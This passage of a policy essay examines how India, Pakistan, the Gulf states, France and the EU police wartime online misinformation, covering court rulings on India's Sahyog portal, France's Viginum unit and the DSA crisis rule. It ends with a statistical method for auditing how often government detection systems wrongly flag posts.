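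Gokhale's point about the courts is weaker in wartime, because a post may matter for only a day while a case takes months. Her point about bias is fairer, since a government employee can check a fact honestly. But the majority's objection applied even to a unit with honest staff and a very low error rate, because the constitution did not allow such a unit that power over criticism of the government.

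After the ruling, the state government of Maharashtra invited bids for a unit to track "malicious, inaccurate" content. This plan does not necessarily conflict with the judgment, because tracking and rebutting posts is different from threatening a platform over them.

### Why X lost in Karnataka

X challenged Sahyog in another court and lost. The company argued that Section 79(3)(b) only sets out when a platform loses its legal protection, and does not allow officials to block content. Only Section 69A does that, and it requires review by a committee and written reasons, according to the summary of X's case in Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*. X relied on *Shreya Singhal*, the 2015 judgment in which India's Supreme Court upheld Section 69A partly because of those safeguards.

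On 24 September 2025 Justice M. Nagaprasanna of the Karnataka High Court dismissed the case. According to *Karnataka High Court Refuses To Issue Notice On DIGIPUB News Foundation's Plea* (James, 2026), he held that Section 79(3)(b) independently authorises officials to issue blocking orders through the portal. He also held that X, an American company, could not invoke a right to free speech that the constitution reserves for citizens. He thought social media needed regulation and called Sahyog "an instrument of public good".

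The point about citizenship is a legitimate reading of the constitution, but it left the most important interests out of the case. Indian journalists could have relied on the right that X lacked, but Nagaprasanna refused an application to take part from DigiPub, an association of Indian digital news publishers. DigiPub, the journalist Abhinandan Sekhri and X all appealed. Like the US Supreme Court in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Karnataka court disposed of much of the free speech argument by deciding who could make it.

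X warned that the ruling would let "millions of police officers" issue arbitrary orders, the news site Scroll reported. A month later the government amended the rule so that only officials at the level of joint secretary or an equivalent rank may issue notices, and police notices must come from a deputy inspector general or someone more senior. The Press Information Bureau (2025), the government's press service, said the change would also bring precise descriptions of the unlawful content and periodic review at a higher level. The *Information Technology Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code Amendment Rules 2025* (2025) require a "reasoned intimation, in writing".

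These limits are useful, and authorising fewer officers should reduce the number of careless notices. But the reviewers are still part of the government that sends the notices. The Goa police complaint, which identified no post, came more than five months after the government announced the requirement for precision.

### Four stayed cases and a shorter deadline

In February 2026 Kamra and the lawyer Haresh Jagtiani brought new cases against Sahyog in Bombay, where judges had been more sympathetic to free speech. The government then asked the Supreme Court to take over those cases and the two appeals in Karnataka. On 22 July the court stayed all four while it considered the request (Supreme Court of India, *Union of India versus Digipub News India Foundation*, 2026). It did not suspend the portal, so officials could keep sending notices while the existing challenges were on hold. Because of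 the stay, the Bombay court adjourned its two cases indefinitely, according to Free Press Journal's *Bombay HC Adjourns Kunal Kamra's Plea Against Sahyog Portal Sine Die*. No later Supreme Court ruling is known.

The government appealed the Bombay judgment on the Fact Check Unit in December 2024. The Supreme Court took up the appeal only on 10 March 2026, when it said it would settle the law (Anand, 2026, *SC to decide legality of Centre's fact-check unit*). It left the Bombay judgment in force. The government says the Bombay and Karnataka rulings contradict each other and wants the court to hear all the cases together. According to The Tech Trace's *SC stays challenges to Section 79(3)(b) content takedown regime*, however, the rulings concern separate clauses, one on what users may not post and the other on how platforms must remove it.

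That distinction is correct, but the clauses overlap in practice. Although an official can no longer use the Fact Check Unit to declare a post about the government false, the same official can select misinformation as a ground on the Sahyog form and send the request to a platform that complies automatically. The official must claim that the post is unlawful, which the Fact Check Unit did not have to do, but nobody independent checks that claim before the platform removes the post.

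Meanwhile, the ministry cut the time platforms have to act on a removal notice from as much as 36 hours to three, starting on 20 February 2026. The same amendments require labels on AI-generated material and expand platforms' duties to detect certain content proactively, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026). So although Sahyog does not include detection software, the Indian system is coming to rely on it through the platforms. A three-hour limit makes sense for a forged evacuation notice, but it leaves little time to check whether a report of a lost aircraft is true.

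Proposed changes would extend official control further. A draft amendment would apply blocking provisions written for news publishers to all users, according to a legal analysis published by Mondaq. It would also make platforms follow the ministry's advisories or risk legal action. In August the ministry was considering issuing that rule separately, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). In November the government was weighing whether to make platforms liable for content that their algorithms promote, according to Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026). X was still resisting Sahyog in August, when it asked the Gujarat High Court to modify a direction to join the portal, according to LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026).

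Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the ministry advised platforms to show affected users the government's notice, including the alleged violation. People who know why their post was removed can contest the decision, which most of the British and Israeli units' targets could not do. But the advisory does not cover orders under Section 69A, the provision with the wartime powers, including those that cost users their accounts.

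### Pakistan's law on false information

In January 2025, four months before the conflict, Pakistan's parliament amended the Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act, the country's cybercrime law. The new Section 26A allows up to three years in prison for spreading information that a person knows or "has reason to believe" is false and that is likely to cause fear, panic or disorder. The amendments also provided for a social media regulator with the power to have content removed and a new agency to investigate cybercrime.

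Section 26A does not require proof that anyone panicked. The phrase "reason to believe" also lets prosecutors charge a reporter who was careless, or whom investigators consider careless, as well as one who lied. In March 2025, federal investigators arrested Farhan Mallick, founder of the online outlet Raftar, and Waheed Murad, a reporter for *Urdu News*, under the cybercrime law. Courts released both on bail. In July, two months after the fighting, it emerged that an Islamabad magistrate had ordered the blocking of 27 YouTube channels, several of them run by journalists, for content that investigators called anti-state. A higher court soon suspended the order for two of the journalists.

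These actions show how much a government can do with a broadly worded offence. They came before and after the four days of fighting, and the war may not have caused them. Software may not have found the posts either, since an investigator needs only a browser to watch a well-known journalist's channel. Khan and Dad concluded in *Disinformation in Warfare in the Age of AI and Synthetic Media*, an analysis for Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation, that both India and Pakistan had censored opposing views during the conflict.

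The same analysis shows how an honest error can look like wartime disinformation. On 3 March 2026 Al Jazeera reported that Pakistan had partly closed its airspace. The aviation notice had only made some routes unavailable at certain hours. Pakistan's airports authority explained this and the broadcaster issued a correction, so the public got accurate information without an arrest.

Officials and their supporters make worse mistakes. A few days earlier, political figures and pages belonging to Pakistan's ruling party had shared footage of the 2003 American bombing of Baghdad, presented as air strikes on the Afghan Taliban. Afghanistan's defence ministry falsely claimed drone strikes on a Pakistani airbase. If police enforced Section 26A evenly, they would have to investigate the ruling party's pages as well as its critics.

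### Rumours and strike videos in the Gulf

The Gulf states faced widespread false stories after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. AI-generated scenes of Dubai's Burj Khalifa in flames were among the fakes that drew tens of millions of views and confused residents. A person who believed such a video might flee along a dangerous road or call emergency services that other people needed. Genuine videos can help an attacker, which is why Israel asked Meta to restrict images of war damage.

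Laws in the region already covered both kinds of post more broadly than these dangers require. The United Arab Emirates' 2021 cybercrime law sets a minimum of one year in prison for spreading false or misleading rumours online, or news that contradicts official announcements, and two years during a crisis or emergency. Qatar amended its penal code in 2020 to allow up to five years in prison for spreading false or biased news with intent to harm national interests. A Dubai resident who accurately reported a strike that the authorities had denied could break the Emirati law, much as a Russian could break Russian law by describing the killings in Bucha.

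Software would have trouble applying such laws fairly. The false story about the Pakistani airbase was accompanied by a video of a suspected Iranian drone strike on a high-rise in Bahrain. A program that matched copies of the video would flag the original as well as the false version, because only the caption differs. Chatbots were also unreliable. X's Grok told users that some synthetic war footage was real, while other users posted screenshots from unverified AI tools to argue that a genuine video of Israel's prime minister was fake, as others had done with the photographs from Tehran.

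The laws show what powers Gulf police had when the war began, but not how many people they arrested in each country, whom they detained or whether AI monitoring led them to any of the posts.

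## Legal limits set in advance, and how an auditor could measure error

India, Pakistan and the Gulf states entered the wars of 2025 and 2026 with laws that gave officials broad powers over online posts. France wrote narrower rules in 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, for a new detection unit called Viginum. The unit looks for covert foreign campaigns in French online debate. It is part of the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which coordinates security policy for the prime minister, and had 56 staff at the end of 2024.

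A decree created the unit in July 2021. A second decree, in December, allowed the unit to collect personal data automatically. The government issued the second decree after an opinion from the privacy regulator, the CNIL, according to Confrontations Europe (2024).

### France's four conditions

According to Viginum's activity report for 2024 (Viginum, 2025), an operation counts as foreign digital interference only if it meets four conditions: it could harm the nation's fundamental interests; its content is manifestly inaccurate or misleading; that content is spread, or meant to be spread, deliberately, on a large scale, and by artificial or automated means; and a foreign state or other foreign entity is directly or indirectly involved.

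Because all four conditions must apply, they would have kept out many of the people and outlets in other countries' files, such as the British MP David Davis and the three Dutch outlets. They give less protection to someone caught up in a real operation, because they describe the operation as a whole. A genuine user who follows the same accounts as 5,000 bots can still end up on a list, as happened with the American list of Chinese diplomats' followers.

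The condition about content is looser than it looks. Marc-Antoine Brillant, the head of Viginum, told a closed hearing in April 2026 that about 80 percent of operations exploit true material and only 20 percent create something false, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 68* (2026). The word "misleading" therefore has to cover most of the unit's work. This broad reading resembles the British category of malinformation, but French analysts must also find artificial distribution and foreign involvement.

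The December decree let Viginum collect only publicly accessible content, and only from platforms with more than five million unique visitors a month in France. Viginum published the list of 16 platforms, from Dailymotion to YouTube. It could not collect from closed groups or private messages, or use facial recognition or voice identification. Staff had to delete the data within four months.

In 2024 Viginum detected 259 suspicious phenomena and linked 174 of them to foreign interference. It did not link the other 85, which suggests that the conditions do screen cases out. But Brillant told the hearing that the unit had detected around 300 foreign operations that year. The two figures may count different things, and neither measures how many of the findings were wrong.

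### What changed in 2026

Early in 2026 the government merged the two decrees and loosened the limits on data. Nicolas Roche, who heads the secretariat, told the hearing that the government had dropped the five-million threshold because some operations begin on very small platforms. Viginum may also keep data somewhat longer, so that it can recognise networks that persist for years. Roche said the CNIL had approved the new decree.

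Both reasons are sensible. The change openly widens the search but keeps the same definition of foreign interference, so it is a weak example of mission creep. But on small forums, a larger share of what Viginum copies may come from ordinary people who know each other. Roche said that the unit needed to reach more "closed" networks, but also insisted that it uses only open sources. The boundary between a small public forum and a closed group now matters more.

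In return, the government gave more power to the ethics and scientific committee that follows Viginum's work. A member of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, chairs it. At the end of 2024 its eight members included two journalists, a former ambassador and a computer scientist. The committee receives every analysis the unit writes, can make recommendations and publishes an annual report. It now also supervises the unit's daily work, including data collection, and publishes an opinion on Viginum's annual report.

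The committee is not known to have stopped a collection, reversed a finding or had a request to a platform withdrawn. It may have corrected mistakes privately, since it sees the unit's analyses. However, it is attached to the same secretariat that runs Viginum, and it can make recommendations but cannot forbid anything. Its members also learn little from finished analyses about innocent accounts that appear only in the underlying data.

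### Referrals and unequal delays

Besides describing disinformation campaigns, Viginum reported fake accounts to platforms and fake websites to Afnic, the association that manages French web addresses, during the municipal elections of March 2026. Roche stressed that the platforms and Afnic, "not the state", closed the accounts and websites after checking the reports. Israeli prosecutors made much the same argument about their referrals, but the judge who wrote the main opinion in that case rejected it.

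France was more open than most countries about this work. Officials published a bulletin every Friday, even when they had found nothing, and warned parties and candidates before naming an operation that affected them. They detected four or five large operations, most of which had little visibility.

A left-wing deputy, Arnaud Le Gall, asked why officials had attributed an operation against one Paris candidate to the Russian network Storm-1516, but had not attributed operations against three candidates from his party. He cited a press report linking those operations to Israeli companies. Roche replied that a new network takes longer to trace. Brillant said it takes six hours to trace a known network and sometimes two and a half months to trace a new one. This technical explanation is plausible, but it means that candidates targeted by a known network get an answer before the vote, while others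 may not. An auditor could check whether such delays affect one political camp more than others.

### A bill that reaches domestic speech

Other parts of the state are pushing to go beyond foreign campaigns. In May 2026 the government sent the Conseil d'État a bill on foreign interference in democratic life. Under the bill, a judge could order hosting companies or internet providers to stop the deliberate, massive and artificial spread of manifestly inaccurate or misleading claims of fact that threaten fundamental national interests. French judges already have a similar power during certain national election campaigns, but the new one would apply all year.

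The Conseil d'Etat's *Avis sur un projet de loi* (2026) noted that the bill did not make foreign origin an essential condition. The government's impact study described no domestic case that would justify this, and the Conseil told the government to supply some. The Conseil also suggested a title without the word "foreign", but the government kept the old one when it presented the bill, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à la lutte contre les ingérences étrangères* (2026), six days later.

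The Conseil narrowed the power in other ways. It removed protecting France's scientific and economic potential from the list of grounds, but added the regular functioning of institutions. With the government's agreement, it limited the procedure to serious and imminent harm, and allowed a publisher who had not taken part in the case to ask the judge to lift an order. The procedure still excludes opinions, parody, partial inaccuracies and simple exaggeration. It offers much stronger safeguards than a referral, because the applicant has to prove the case to a judge. The Conseil doubted, however, that even a fast judge could keep up with a false story.

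Some French senators want to go further. *Rapport d'information* (Lafon, Evren and Robert, 2026) examined the regulation of online information for the Senate, and a summary by the Sénat (2026) treats "foreign or domestic" manipulation as one threat to democracy. Atlantico's *Délit "d'ingérence intérieure"* (2026), a hostile commentary, called domestic interference a vague concept and accused the senators of designing a system to control opinion. The accusation overstates what a parliamentary report can do, but the complaint about vagueness is fair. A French citizen accused of domestic interference for campaigning hard against a war could not answer the charge by showing that no foreign sponsor was involved.

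Senators examining the bill on 20 October complained that it did not go far enough (David, 2026, *La présidentielle déjà ciblée par «une centaine d'opérations» numériques d'ingérences étrangères*). The interior minister said about a hundred foreign digital interference operations had already targeted the 2027 presidential election. No final vote is known.

### Article 36 and Europe's crisis power

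The European Union also wrote a crisis rule in advance. Article 36 of the Digital Services Act, its main law on online platforms, applies when extraordinary circumstances create a serious threat to public security or public health in the Union or a significant part of it. The preamble mentions armed conflict as a possible cause of such a crisis. The European Commission can invoke the rule only after a board of national regulators recommends it.

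The Commission can then require the largest platforms and search engines to assess whether their services contribute to the threat, take proportionate measures against it and report the results. The platform chooses the measures, which might include changing its moderation, recommendations or advertising. It must consider their effect on users' rights. The requirements last for up to three months, and the Commission can extend them by up to three more if the board recommends it. The Commission must publish its decision and report to the European Parliament and the member states.

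That end date is the best part of the design. Meta lowered its classifier thresholds on its own authority in October 2023 and had not restored them two months later. A decision under Article 36 would have set a public deadline for any such measure it required. But a platform could still respond by lowering its thresholds, and the article sets no maximum for wrongful removals.

No Article 36 decision is known from the wars of 2025 and 2026. The fighting between India and Pakistan probably did not threaten security inside the Union, though the war with Iran might have qualified. In September 2026 EU DisinfoLab described the crisis response under the act as "patchy". France handled its municipal elections with national staff and ordinary reports to platforms. Roche told deputies that the Commission should use Article 35, which requires the largest services to reduce systemic risks at all times,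 more forcefully. Over the summer the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, so a future crisis decision could cover a chatbot.

Other parts of the act come closer to measuring error. Platforms must publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, and the largest ones must break these down by official EU language. Arabic, Russian and Ukrainian are not official EU languages, so the breakdown need not cover the languages of many of the people most affected by recent wars. The reporting duty also applies only to companies, and a ministry that sends them mistaken referrals has no equivalent duty.

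### What the AI laws leave out

The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an intelligence service or a private contractor. A monitoring tool that a company sells to both advertisers and ministries can still fall under the act, because its use is not exclusive to those purposes. Even then, the act's stricter duties on testing and records may not apply, because its list of high-risk uses includes certain kinds of police work but not disinformation monitoring as such.

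The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, leaves a similar gap. It does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security interests, provided those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. Britain signed the convention a year after renaming its Counter Disinformation Unit the National Security Online Information Team. The new name does not determine whether the exemption applies, but a government that describes this work as national security could use that description to argue that it does.

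Human rights treaties still cover these systems, and Khan's 2022 report for the United Nations set out how governments should apply them in armed conflict. Khan recommended that states uphold human rights standards alongside the laws of war, stop spreading disinformation themselves, refrain from shutting down the internet and protect independent journalism. She also wanted platforms to take particular care in conflict zones and apply their policies consistently across countries and languages. This is good advice, but it doesn't require a ministry to measure how often its classifier is wrong.

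### How an audit would work

To measure error, an independent auditor has to review a sample of posts. The agency needs a log that records each flagged post, its score, the software version, the threshold, the analyst's decision and what happened next. It also needs a random sample of the posts that the software scanned but did not flag. It should copy the posts in both groups when it logs or samples them, because posts disappear. Under France's original four-month rule, an auditor would have had to draw a sample at least three times a year.

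The auditor then mixes flagged and unflagged posts and hides the software's scores and decisions from the people labelling them. Two speakers of the relevant dialect judge each post separately, and a third settles disagreements. They apply the system's written definition, using the evidence available on the day of the post. They must be allowed to answer "unresolved". Otherwise they would have to choose a culprit for the explosion at the Al-Ahli hospital, and the audit would repeat the kind of error it was meant to find. Because flagged posts are overrepresented in the mixture, the auditor weights the results to reflect the true proportions.

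The labellers should also record whether each flagged post falls within the purpose for which the government set up the system. Davis's post about lockdown modelling might correctly match a search for criticism of the government but fall outside that purpose. The share of flagged posts that fall outside it, tracked from year to year, would be a rough measure of mission creep.

A separate team should label each post's political stance, for example as supporting the war, opposing it or neither, because reviewers who judge both stance and truth may let one influence the other. The auditor can also write matched pairs of posts, such as "our army is lying about its losses" and "their army is lying about its losses", and check whether the software treats them alike.

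An auditor should report both precision and the false positive rate for each language and stance. A sample of unflagged posts would have given BSR much of the information it lacked when it compared Meta's moderation of Arabic and Hebrew content.

### How many posts an auditor needs

To estimate precision within 3 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, the auditor needs about 1,070 randomly chosen flagged posts. The calculation assumes a precision of 50 percent, the hardest case:

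1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.03² = 1,067

The size of the country hardly affects the margin of error. For the hypothetical ministry with 108,900 flags and a precision of 8.3 percent, sampling the same number of flags would give a margin of less than 2 percentage points.

Comparing two groups takes a different calculation. Suppose the software wrongly flags 1 percent of legitimate posts in the standard language and 3 percent in a dialect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, the auditor needs about 770 legitimate posts from each group:

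(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.97) ÷ 0.02² = 764

A slightly more careful formula gives just under 770. The auditor would expect about eight wrong flags in one group and 23 in the other. The audit would still have a one in five chance of missing the difference, so one clean result does not prove equal treatment.

| What the auditor wants to know | Posts needed |
|---|---|
| Precision, within 3 points | About 1,070 flagged posts |
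| Whether false positive rates of 1% and 3% differ | About 770 legitimate posts per group |
| Whether rates of 1% and 2% differ | About 2,300 per group |
| Any 1% and 3% difference among five groups | About 1,300 per group |
| Recall of about 90%, within 3 points | About 350,000 unflagged posts |

The figure for five groups is higher because there are ten pairs to compare. With that many comparisons, one may look significant by chance, so the test must be stricter.

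If the agency counts every post it scans in each dialect, the auditor can estimate the false positive rate without a separate sample of legitimate posts. In the earlier dialect example, the software scanned 500,000 posts and flagged 15,435. If a sample shows that 97 percent of those flags are wrong, the software flagged about 15,000 innocent posts, a false positive rate of about 3 percent. This method works only if someone has sorted the 500,000 posts by dialect correctly, and software often has trouble with that too.

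These figures are calculated as if errors were independent, but in practice errors cluster, because one mistaken judgement about a network can affect every account in it. Suppose an auditor of a unit like Viginum checks 20 accounts from each of 54 operations, 1,080 in all. If errors within an operation are moderately correlated, at 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the sample gives only about as much information as 225 independent accounts. The margin of error on precision grows from 3 percentage points to about 6.5. Checking fewer accounts from each of more operations would reduce the margin.

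### Why missed posts are so hard to count

Recall takes far more work to measure because the missed posts are scattered among millions of innocent ones. The hypothetical ministry's classifier misses 1,000 pieces of disinformation among nearly 9.9 million unflagged posts, so a reviewer would have to read about 9,900 posts to find one. To estimate recall within 3 percentage points, the auditor needs about 35 misses, which means reading about 350,000 posts. This assumes the number of correct flags is already known exactly. If each reviewer reads 140 posts a day, 100 reviewers would need 25 days to read every post in the sample once.

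A smaller sample can be badly misleading. If reviewers read 3,000 unflagged posts and find no disinformation, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. The ministry might then have missed almost 10,000 disinformation posts, so its recall could be anywhere from 48 to 100 percent.

Labelling mistakes make this worse. If reviewers wrongly label one innocent post in 1,000 as disinformation, they will report about 350 false misses in that large sample alongside the 35 real ones. Every apparent miss therefore needs a second and third review.

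The 0.1 percent rate in the ministry example is realistic. A Viginum report of September 2025, which a deputy quoted at the April hearing, put false information at 0.16 percent of the time people in France spend on media. That figure is close, although it measures time rather than posts.

An auditor with less money can concentrate on posts just below the threshold, where misses are more likely, and weight the results accordingly. The auditor can also test the system on known disinformation from fact-checkers or foreign partners, though this covers only the kinds already found. An audit with a modest budget should measure wrongful flags properly and give only a broad range for recall.

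### Would publication help an enemy?

Officials may object that publishing error rates would show a hostile state where to attack. This objection is reasonable for recall, the share of disinformation a system catches. If a ministry announced that it caught 95 percent of disinformation in one dialect and 40 percent in another, propagandists would know which to use. Recall for a particular enemy narrative and the system's exact threshold would be just as useful to them.

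The objection that publishing error rates helps an enemy is much weaker for wrongful flags. An enemy who learns that the software flags 3 percent of innocent posts in a dialect does not learn how to avoid being flagged. The rates of wrongful flags and missed disinformation both depend on the threshold, so the figures may contain hints, but hostile operators can already test a system by posting variations and seeing which disappear.

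Delaying publication removes most of the remaining risk. A ministry could release figures six months after the sampling period, when its software and the enemy's campaigns will probably have changed. It could publish totals for each language and stance without naming topics, accounts or thresholds, and combine groups too small to report safely. Auditors with security clearance could see the rest and give the recall figures to a parliamentary committee in private. Ministers should not be able to choose the sample or edit the public figures.

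France already discloses more sensitive material than error rates. Viginum has released the code of two tools for detecting AI-generated content, and its weekly election bulletins showed foreign operators which of their campaigns it had found. Brillant said the unit's strength lies in its analysts' expertise, not its tools. If so, publishing how often those analysts are wrong about French users would give away little.

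Politicians may fear the embarrassment of publishing error rates more than they fear the enemy. A headline could accurately report that nine in ten of the hypothetical ministry's flags are wrong, and hostile media would repeat it. The ministry could respond by also publishing what happened after each flag, since ninety wrong flags that an analyst discards in a minute do far less harm than ninety that lead to removals. Britain could require it to publish both error rates and outcomes in a law founding its planned information centre, before the centre has any results to hide.
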